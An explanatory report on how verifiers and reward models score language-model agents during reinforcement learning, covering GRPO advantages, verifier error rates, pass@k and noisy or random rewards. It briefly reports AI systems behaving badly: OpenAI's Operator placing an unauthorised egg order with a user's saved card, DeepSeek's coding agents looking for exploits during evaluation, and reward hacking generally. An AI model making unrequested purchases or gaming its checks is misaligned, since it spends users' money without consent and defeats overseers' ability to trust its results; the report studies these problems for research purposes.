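# Reliable reward models for AI agents: the verifier problem across domains

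## What a verifier does when an AI agent is trained

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. Since late 2024, AI companies have applied it heavily to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. The same models now also work as agents that click through websites, edit code or change records in office software. After each action, they receive something new to react to, such as a page or an error message.

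Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, because mathematically it is a rule for choosing the next token or action. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, including the task, every action and every observation. A *verifier* is any program or model that judges whether an attempt, or part of one, is correct. When the judgment comes from a trained or prompted model and serves as the reward, the verifier is also a *reward model*. Only the verifier's scores enter the training update, so the designers' intentions affect the policy only to the extent that the scores reflect them.

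### One training step

*Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, reduces the training to a short cycle: sample several answers to each of several questions, adjust the model towards the correct ones, and repeat on the same data. A common rule for the adjustment is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt should score, and then credits the model for beating the prediction. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average score of several attempts by the model at the same task.

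For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. Suppose the policy tries a task eight times and the verifier gives 1 to two attempts and 0 to the other six. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. For pass-or-fail rewards with k passes, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, here √12/8, or about 0.433. Each passing attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failing one (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. The optimiser then changes the model's parameters so that the tokens of the two passing attempts become more probable and those of the six failing attempts less so, in proportion to these numbers. Two brakes keep the change small: a limit on how far a single update can profit from shifting a token's probability, and a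 penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

In practice, each training step uses many groups of attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of 512 attempts per step.

The table gives the same calculation for other results in a group of eight.

| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
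|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the top and bottom rows, where every attempt fails or every attempt passes, no reward differs from the mean. Software adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, so all eight advantages are zero and the group does not change the policy, however much computing the attempts used. More generally, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the push from one task equals σ times the contrast between its passing and failing attempts. For a given contrast, an evenly split group therefore moves the model most, even though a lone success has the largest individual advantage.

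Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a task with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is about 10% when p is 0.25 and about 66% when p is 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. With eight attempts per problem, 44% of the groups would provide no learning signal, and with 64 attempts, 17% would provide none. Those figures are for a model that is not being updated. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the range of useful tasks shrinks during training because the policy masters more of them, and that a dashboard can look healthy after learning has stopped. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes the same problem for agents that call tools.

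One remedy is to use a reward with a range of values instead of pass or fail. Another, used in a GRPO variant called DAPO, is to discard groups in which every attempt gets the same reward and sample again. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, DAPO improved performance on the hardest tasks fastest but drew 3.5 times as many samples. The simulated policies had only one parameter each, so the exact factor may not carry over to language models. In any case, the extra samples would be a bigger burden when each attempt is a long browser session than when it is a page of algebra.

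### Verifiable rewards and human preferences

The scores in this example came from a check with a definite answer. In an earlier and still common approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model is trained to predict which one they would prefer. The policy then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert illustrates the difference with two prompts. One asks for an explanation of opportunity cost in economics, which can be more or less clear, complete or helpful but has no single correct answer, so scoring it requires learned preferences. The other asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, which is 77, so a line of code can check the model's final number.

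*Tulu 3* (2024) named the second approach *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). It kept the training objective of the human-feedback method, including the penalty for drift, but replaced the reward model with a checking function. A correct response earned 10 points and any other response earned 0. The roughly 30,000 training prompts were school and competition mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that a program can test. Lambert, who worked on the project, recalls that the team first meant to call it learning from "ground truth" rewards. "Verifiable" is a broader term, since unit tests (small programs that run code on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones) can confirm a solution even when thousands of different solutions would be correct.

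Developers often use both. *DeepSeek-R1* describes fixed rules for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models trained on preferences for general requests. Another language model, rather than people, judged the pairs of responses used to train the helpfulness reward model. Training used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because longer use could lead to *reward hacking*, in which the policy earns reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

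### Three families of verifier

Programs are the cheapest verifiers and usually the most consistent. An answer checker extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a key. Other programs run submitted code against tests, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean. When an agent attempts a task, a program can check the resulting state, for instance whether a shop's database now holds the right order. Calling a task "verifiable" means only that such a check exists. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that a checker that compares strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, although they are equal.

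Step scorers, usually called *process reward models*, grade the individual steps of an attempt. Their training labels come either from people, who mark each step as sound or mistaken, or from an automatic estimate. To make the estimate, a model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the share of completions that end correctly becomes that step's value. Step scorers help with *credit assignment*, which is working out which steps caused a success or a failure. But a step scorer is itself a learned model, and training may teach a policy to exploit its errors. DeepSeek used no learned reward models in R1's reasoning training for that reason, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing.

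Language-model judges read an attempt and return a verdict or a score. They may use a reference answer, a *rubric* (a list of criteria, often with different weights), or only the task description. They can assess work that no short program can check, such as an essay or forty screenshots of a web session, but they make mistakes. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, generative judges erred mostly by accepting wrong work, whereas answer-matching programs erred mostly by rejecting correct work.

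### Outcome, process and the measures of error

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result of an attempt. Under GRPO, every token in the attempt gets the same advantage from this reward, so in a passing solution even detours and lucky errors get the same credit as sound steps. A *process reward* scores the quality of individual steps or sub-goals. In the process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. A mistake in step three therefore lowers the advantage of tokens in steps one to three, but doesn't count against sound steps that follow.

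The word "process" is often used more loosely for agents. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compute the process reward by dividing the points earned on a rubric of sub-goals by the points available. Their outcome reward is a yes-or-no judgment on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Verifiers of every family make two kinds of error. The *false positive rate* is the share of failed attempts that the verifier accepts, and the *false negative rate* is the share of successful attempts that it rejects. The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of accepted attempts that are failures, which can be much higher. If 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed and both error rates are 10%, the verifier accepts 90 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures, so half of the rewarded attempts are failures. The effect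 can be starker within a GRPO group. If all eight attempts failed and the verifier wrongly accepts one, that attempt has an advantage of +2.65, and the group only trains the model to imitate that failure.

Plain accuracy hides this kind of problem. In the same 1,000 attempts, a verifier that rejected everything would agree with the truth 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that chance would produce:

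κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement between two judges, and pₑ is the rate expected if each gave verdicts at random in its usual proportions. Kappa is 1 when the judges agree perfectly, and 0 for the verifier that rejects everything, because its pₒ and pₑ are both 0.9.

### What makes an agent's work hard to judge

A mathematics problem with a numerical answer is easy to verify. One of the tasks used by Rosset and colleagues is harder to verify, though most people would call it a simple errand. The agent must find the best men's face wash according to the magazines GQ or Men's Health, then buy it on Amazon.

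*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes conventional language-model training as a single-step decision problem, with one prompt, one response and one score. An agent instead makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. The face-wash run produced fourteen screenshots, and other computer tasks take hundreds of actions. The step that decides success may come in the middle, so a verifier that looks only at the last screen can miss it.

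Much of the relevant state is also hidden. The agent sees a web page but not the shop's stock list or order records, and a verifier working from the trajectory has no more information about them than the agent did. The verifier also has the agent's own account of events, which may be wrong. In the face-wash run, the agent wrote the brand "Cardon" as "Caron", and the verifier caught the error only by comparing the text with the screenshots.

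The agent could reach the same purchase through a link in the magazine article, Amazon's search box or a general search engine, so a verifier that accepts only one sequence of clicks would reject good work. Fixed success criteria can also reject good work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent that failed an evaluation as written even though it had found a better solution for the user.

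An agent can also reach the goal but cause side effects along the way, such as adding a warranty nobody wanted. A rubric written before the attempt cannot list them all, so Rosset and colleagues search each trajectory for them separately. One such side effect occurred outside the laboratory in February 2025, after Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to look for cheap eggs. It found some at $5.99 on one site, ran into a $20 minimum order, and switched to the delivery service Instacart, where Fowler's account had a saved credit card. Fowler had walked away from the computer when he got an alert for a purchase. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, he had requested a price comparison, and the unauthorised order came to $31.43. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.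 A verifier that checked only whether the agent had found a price for eggs would have accepted the run.

An agent can fail through no fault of its own, for example because the face wash is out of stock or Amazon demands a login that the agent does not have. Under the scheme of Rosset and colleagues, an agent that finds the right product, hits a login wall and clearly reports it earns full process credit but fails on outcome. Neither score is obviously the right one to train on. The outcome reward treats a flawless but blocked attempt like one that chose the wrong product, while the process reward can credit effort that left the user with nothing. If the item sells out halfway through a group of eight attempts, the outcome reward also credits the early attempts for lucky timing.

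Finally, the instruction itself is ambiguous. The two magazines may recommend different products. The user said "buy", but the rubric for this task expects the agent to stop just before committing to the purchase. Rosset and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the user named Resy but the table was booked through OpenTable. They judge by the user's primary intent and tolerate trivial differences, such as rounding $5.95 to $6. Other people would be stricter or more lenient. When two annotators independently judged the same 106 web runs, they disagreed about the outcome of 22 (kappa 0.57) and about the process in 29 (kappa 0.45). Researchers measure automatic verifiers against labels like these, so a verifier with a kappa near 0.6 on such tasks may already agree with people about as well as people agree with one another.

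## What reinforcement learning has achieved for reasoning models

Reinforcement learning produced its first large gains in reasoning in mathematics and programming contests, where answers are easiest to check. OpenAI released a preview of its model o1 in September 2024 and the full version that December. Before answering, o1 writes a *chain of thought*, intermediate reasoning in which it can try a method, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning for this skill but did not publish the training problems or the reward, so outsiders could measure o1's performance but could not determine what caused it.

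### R1-Zero and the AIME

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 made such tracing possible. Developers usually pre-train a language model on a vast collection of text to produce a *base model*, train it to imitate worked examples (*supervised fine-tuning*), and then apply reinforcement learning. For the experimental model R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the worked examples and applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, so reinforcement learning is the only difference between the two models.

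The reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores, one for accuracy and one for format. The accuracy score was based on a rule that checked the final answer in mathematics and on test cases that checked programs. The format score required the model to enclose its reasoning in a pair of tags. Neither score depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) is a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Some early accounts, including *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give the single-attempt figure as 71.0%.

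The model's answers also grew steadily longer, and it began to check its work and explore alternatives, although DeepSeek had written no examples of either for it to copy. In one excerpt, it breaks off a derivation with "Wait, wait" and goes back to its first steps. Score and length both jumped at around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, so part of the late gain came from letting the model reason at greater length.

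R1-Zero's improvement was narrow. The model mixed Chinese and English within a single chain of thought and was hard to read. It scored only 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of replies to general requests. DeepSeek built the final R1 by alternating supervised fine-tuning with more reinforcement learning, which raised the AlpacaEval score to 87.6%. The AIME score rose only slightly, from 77.9% to 79.8%, and the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 75.8% to 71.5%.

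On SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix reported problems in real software projects, R1-Zero scored 43.2% and R1 49.2%. DeepSeek explains that it made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering because attempts took so long to evaluate. R1 also could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. Its success is therefore good evidence about short problems with checkable answers, but weak evidence about agents. An outside researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* nevertheless called it "quite influential", and many of the experiments described below use the same training rule, GRPO.

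### Proofs in plain language

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires proofs, which can run to several pages and cannot be graded by comparing a final number with an answer key. In a June 2025 podcast interview, the mathematician Terence Tao described this as an obstacle to training: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those."

A month later, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems from that year's IMO. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, in two 4.5-hour sessions without internet access, code or other tools. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI organised the test itself, and three former IMO medallists graded the proofs independently.

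Alexander Wei, a researcher on the project, said the system was a general reasoning model, not trained specifically for the IMO. The team credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, along with heavy computing while the model worked. Another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, said the same reinforcement learning system had helped train both ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and a model that came second in a programming contest after writing code for nearly ten hours.

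If the team's account is right, reinforcement learning had already moved beyond answers that a simple program can check. But the announcement left out what supplied the reward for a proof during training, which is the most important detail here. The score also doesn't show how much of the result came from the new training and how much from the extra computing.

By late 2026, language models had solved open problems in mathematics. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) write that models now solve reasoning problems that would have counted as research contributions a few years ago. A correct proof shows what a model can do but not which stage of training produced that ability, so crediting reinforcement learning requires an account of how the model was trained.

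### Training agents at scale

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has described how it used reinforcement learning to train two open models. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning stage in which the model learned from real and synthetic environments. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on text and images together. It also introduces Agent Swarm, which splits a task among agents working in parallel and finishes up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Both models also had new pre-training, so it is impossible to tell from their final scores alone how much reinforcement learning contributed.

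DeepSeek (2026) gives more detail in its September report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The company used a standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and *distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate the outputs of other models (here, more than 40). It put its effort into producing tasks, each consisting of a problem, an environment and a way to verify the result, and introduced no new training algorithm.

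DeepSeek built its coding tasks from public software projects and from sessions in which staff and partners had worked with coding agents. One AI agent checks whether a project can run and whether a program can verify changes to it. It then chooses a starting point and designs the checks, some of which should fail before the work and pass afterwards, while others should pass throughout. A second agent builds the environment and removes any traces of the solution. Several more agents then attempt the task, and an inspector reads their trajectories for errors, mismatches between the task and its checks, and opportunities to cheat. A repair agent fixes what the inspector finds, and the task goes through verification again. DeepSeek also trains the model itself to construct better tasks, rewarding it for their difficulty and correctness.

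The resulting model did much better than its predecessor on most agent tasks, while its gains on reasoning tests were smaller.

| Benchmark | Type of task | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| MathArena Apex | Competition mathematics | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work in a command-line terminal | 82.7% | 90.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Longer terminal tasks | 7.6% | 30.0% |
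| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 54.4% | 74.2% |
| AutomationBench | General agent work | 37.7% | 54.8% |

DeepSeek attributes essentially all the gains from post-training to the scale, diversity and verifiability of its tasks and environments. The table cannot confirm this because the base model also changed. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network, compared with 284 billion for V4-Flash, and its base version wrote better code before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's training curves are more direct evidence. Scores on several coding benchmarks kept rising with more reinforcement learning steps, across several *scaffolds*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its actions. But the curves include restarts from merged copies of the model, so not every curve shows a single uninterrupted run.

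Agent scores also depend on factors other than training. With the same model and tasks, the DeepSWE score ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% across eight scaffold configurations. Raising the model's reasoning effort from 25 to 100 on a 100-point scale increased the score from 66.0% to 74.2%. DeepSeek created this effort control through reinforcement learning, by subtracting a penalty for long reasoning from the reward and making the penalty smaller at higher effort settings. But two agents with the same training could still differ by eight points because of their scaffold or effort setting.

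### New ability or better sampling

Even when reinforcement learning clearly improved a model, it is unclear what the model gained. It may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may have become more likely to produce solutions that the base model already found occasionally, which researchers call *sharpening*.

The usual test is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in k independent attempts with probability

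1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this over all problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in none. Its pass@1 has risen from 2% to 45%, yet its pass@256 has fallen from about 99% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base or instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, among others, with versions trained by RLVR. Across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the starting models scored higher once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1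 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

A weak model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, but guessing is unlikely to explain the base model's results. To check, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought by hand for the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to work in programming, where a solution has to pass every test. Reduced variety in the trained model's answers only partly explains the gap. When the researchers raised its sampling temperature to make its output as varied as the base model's, it still fell behind at large k.

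They also tested whether the base model would plausibly have written the trained model's solutions, and found that it assigned them high probability. This test used only two AIME problems, but they used a broader comparison to find that the base model also solved nearly every problem the trained model solved.

The proposed mechanism is that the policy learns only from its own attempts, so an answer it never samples cannot earn a reward. In R1-Zero's published settings, training went through the question set about 1.6 times with 16 attempts per question each time, or roughly 26 attempts at each question on average. If the model had a fixed one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a question on each attempt, it would have only about a 2.5% chance of getting even one success to learn from.

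DeepSeek partly agrees. *DeepSeek-R1* states that pre-trained models already "possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" and that the base model had seen a large amount of mathematics, code and reasoning in its training text. That text included web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add them deliberately. On this view, reinforcement learning selects among solution attempts that pre-training made possible. In distillation, by contrast, a student model can learn from solutions it would not have found itself. Yue and colleagues found that a small model distilled from R1 scored well above its base model at every k they tested.

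The argument about unsampled answers is weaker than it seems because a model's chance of solving a hard problem changes during training. Every update changes parameters that the model uses on all problems. If easy problems teach it to check its algebra, its chance of solving a hard one might rise from one in a million to one in fifty, and it would then start earning rewards on that problem too. A curriculum that orders problems by difficulty aims to use this effect. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

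Yue and colleagues also left open whether much larger training runs would overtake the base model. Their comparison of six training algorithms used 2,000 training problems and eight attempts per problem. Raising the number of attempts to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still ended up ahead. The long runs behind DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash do not settle the question, because the report gives their agent results mostly as single-attempt scores, and a steadily rising pass@1 is compatible with either account.

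The most relevant new evidence by late 2026 concerns agents. Yue and colleagues had suggested that interaction over many turns might give a model experience that it could not generate alone. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) ran their pass@k comparison on such tasks and found the opposite result, with trained agents staying ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. The main experiments used two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO. The result also held for two other algorithms that give more detailed credit to individual steps, and for two other models, one playing the small grid game FrozenLake and the other writing code over several turns.

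The two results can both be right. If an agent gets each action right 70% of the time, it completes a task that needs 20 correct actions in a row about once in 1,250 attempts, and has only about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its accuracy per action to 90%, it succeeds in 12% of single attempts and almost certainly within 256. Training has only made each action more reliable, which is sharpening, but the agent now completes a task that its base model almost never did. For long tasks, whether an ability counts as new therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the comparison allows.

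The dispute matters less to someone who needs one good answer. A base model's advantage at pass@256 is useful only if a reliable verifier can pick the correct answer from 256 candidates every time the model is used. A model trained with RLVR needs the verifier only during training. Getting the correct answer on the first attempt instead of the two-hundredth is a substantial practical achievement, even if training adds no new ability. The loss of coverage would matter more in research, where one correct idea among hundreds may be enough and a proof checker can find it.

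### Gains from random rewards

Another result supports the view that some of the gains came from abilities the base model already had. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models with *spurious rewards*, which carried no useful information about correctness. Depending on the run, the reward was random, depended only on format, or favoured wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Spurious rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models.

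The limit that GRPO places on each update can cause random rewards to change a model in a particular direction. Without it, their effects should cancel out over many groups, because the scores have nothing to do with the attempts. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit, but downward pushes stop at 0.72. Over many updates, the model can become more likely to write what it already tends to write, and if its habits in mathematics are good, its score rises. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that limited updates under random rewards mainly change the model's *entropy*, a measure of how spread out its choices are, and do not extract information from the reward.

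*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes instead that the training switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* offers some support for this, noting that Qwen's technical report acknowledged possible contamination because the training and validation sets of MATH are very similar. If the model had already seen the answers, a 21-point gain would be weak evidence of better reasoning.

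Recall of specific training questions cannot explain every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used strings of random tokens as training questions and coin tosses to decide the rewards. The prompt still told the model to solve the mathematics problem, show its reasoning and put the answer on a final line. After 500 steps, one OLMo 2 checkpoint's score on held-out problems had risen from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different without the mathematics instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Part of the effect may come from the model learning to show its work and finish with an answer in the expected form.

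These results also complicate the earlier finding that random rewards help only Qwen models. When two OLMo 2 checkpoints received the same attempts and the same random rewards, one changed more than the other. The model's state before training seems to matter at least as much as its family. Gupta and Joshi still consider the cause of the gains from spurious rewards an open question.

A higher score after training does not show that the verifier worked. In the Qwen experiment, training with random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain seen with correct rewards, leaving 7.7 points that depended on correctness. An experiment with a new reward needs the same kind of control, preferably on several model families and with problems written after the models' pre-training data was collected.

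### Where the evidence is strong and where it is thin

The best-documented gains are in single-attempt accuracy on short mathematics and programming problems. On these problems, researchers can hold the base model fixed, publish the reward and repeat the comparison. Yue and colleagues, who are sceptical that the training adds new abilities, reproduced the gain with six training algorithms. The choice of algorithm made little difference. On problems similar to those used in training, each trained model's pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256.

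Models achieve impressive scores on software engineering benchmarks, but the reasons for those scores are less certain. In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues cite studies in which a substantial share of reported SWE-bench solutions reflected weak tests or leaked training data. They also consider it unresolved how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the software around it. DeepSeek blocked internet access and deleted project histories during its coding evaluations, but still caught its agents looking for exploits.

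Chen and colleagues find across the literature that a single pass-or-fail signal becomes less informative as agent tasks take more steps. The multi-turn comparison with base models covers only small models and a few environments, so it cannot show whether frontier agents gained new abilities in the same way. There is even less evidence for tasks that have no reliable check, such as writing, an example given in *DeepSeek-R1*. For these tasks, DeepSeek kept reinforcement learning short and relied on human-annotated data.

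## How mistakes in the reward change what a model learns

The random rewards described above carried no information about correctness. Rewards from real verifiers usually carry a good deal, but verifiers also accept some failed attempts and reject some successful ones. The harm depends partly on how often they make these mistakes, and even more on whether the mistakes follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

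### Why the learning signal scales with J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out the effect of the simplest kind of mistake. They assume a pass-or-fail reward whose errors depend only on whether the attempt is truly correct, so every wrong attempt has the same chance of passing. Let a be the false positive rate, b the false negative rate and p the share of the policy's attempts that are correct.

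A correct attempt then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. The average over all attempts is

μ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + Jp, where J = 1 − a − b

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong attempts equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong attempts more often than right ones.

GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward, which leaves an average of J(1 − p) for correct attempts and −Jp for wrong ones, a gap of J. It then divides by the standard deviation, σ = √(μ(1 − μ)), so the gap in average advantage is J/σ. These formulas hold for large groups.

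To turn the gap into a speed of learning, Rad and colleagues treat the policy as a single parameter that shifts probability between right and wrong answers. With small training steps of size η, p then changes at the rate

η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive as long as the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The policy therefore improves if J is above 0, stalls if J is 0, and gets worse if J is below 0.

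Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones, so J is 0.7. If 300 of 1,000 attempts are correct, it accepts 270 of those and 140 of the 700 wrong ones, so 34% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If only 20 are correct, it accepts 18 of those and 196 of the 980 wrong ones, so 92% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. The formula still predicts improvement on the harder task, because being correct raises an attempt's chance of a reward from 20% to 90%.

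The improvement is much slower, though, because the errors also change σ. By the formula, the policy learns the easier task at 65% of the speed it would with a perfect verifier, and the harder task at only 24%. Most of that loss comes from the false positives, because a rare success no longer scores far above the rest of its group when a fifth of the failures also pass. A verifier that accepts no wrong attempts but rejects 30% of correct ones also has a J of 0.7, yet with it the policy learns the harder task at 83% of full speed.

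Small groups add another problem on hard tasks. At a 2% success rate, 85% of groups of eight contain no correct attempt. A perfect verifier would give these groups no learning signal, but the verifier in the example would pass some attempts and fail others in 83% of these groups, so the update would favour some wrong attempts over others. The effects of these errors cancel out over many groups if the errors are random, but add up if the verifier keeps passing the same kind of wrong attempt.

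### Training with flipped rewards

Rad and colleagues tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They checked each program with unit tests, then randomly flipped some verdicts before GRPO used them. The table shows the share of 594 validation problems the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs per setting. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
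|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The verifier from the worked example (second row) produced 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 from clean rewards. At a J of 0 the model barely changed, and a slightly negative J ruined it.

Of the two settings with a J of 0.3, the one with only false positives does 1.4 points worse. Rad and colleagues explain this by how fast errors disappear late in training, but their own equations for that stage predict that the verifier with only false positives should do better. The effect on σ is a better explanation. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the formula gives an advantage gap 2.3 times as large for the verifier with only false negatives as for the one with only false positives.

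*Rate or Fate?* claims that, while J is positive, errors change only the rate of learning and not the final accuracy. The experiment cannot confirm this, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. The claim fails when training includes the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. The reward pushes the policy away from the reference and the penalty pulls it back, so when errors weaken the reward signal, the policy stays closer to where it started. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under such a penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles, so longer training would not recover the difference.

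Some models seem to tolerate far more noise than a cautious developer would accept. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed every reward for randomly chosen questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers 0. With 40% of questions reversed (a J of 0.2), the model's best MATH-500 score was 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards and about 5% before training. At 50%, where J is 0, training failed. But Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% with only 30% of questions reversed (a J of 0.4), where the formula predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to Llama's weaker reasoning before training. They used an older training method than GRPO.

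The Qwen result probably overstates how safe such errors are. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without checking any answers. The MATH-500 score still peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space. Most of the gain on this test evidently did not depend on correct rewards. Memorisation may also have contributed to the gain, as it may have with the random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, when given the first 60% of a problem's text, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

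In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming tasks from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP). Reversing the test results for 20% of groups left the average score within one percentage point of runs with no reversals, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two points. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain.

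Reversing the rewards of a whole group is also a mild form of noise. It flips the sign of every advantage, so if it happens with probability f, an attempt whose correct advantage is A gets (1 − f)A − fA = (1 − 2f)A on average, which has the correct sign as long as f is below one half. If every attempt in a group fails, they all still get the same reward after the reversal, so the model learns nothing from the group. Errors on individual attempts can make the rewards in such a group differ. For example, if each of eight failed attempts independently has a 10% chance of being marked as a success, 57% of such groups contain at least one false success, which gets a large advantage.

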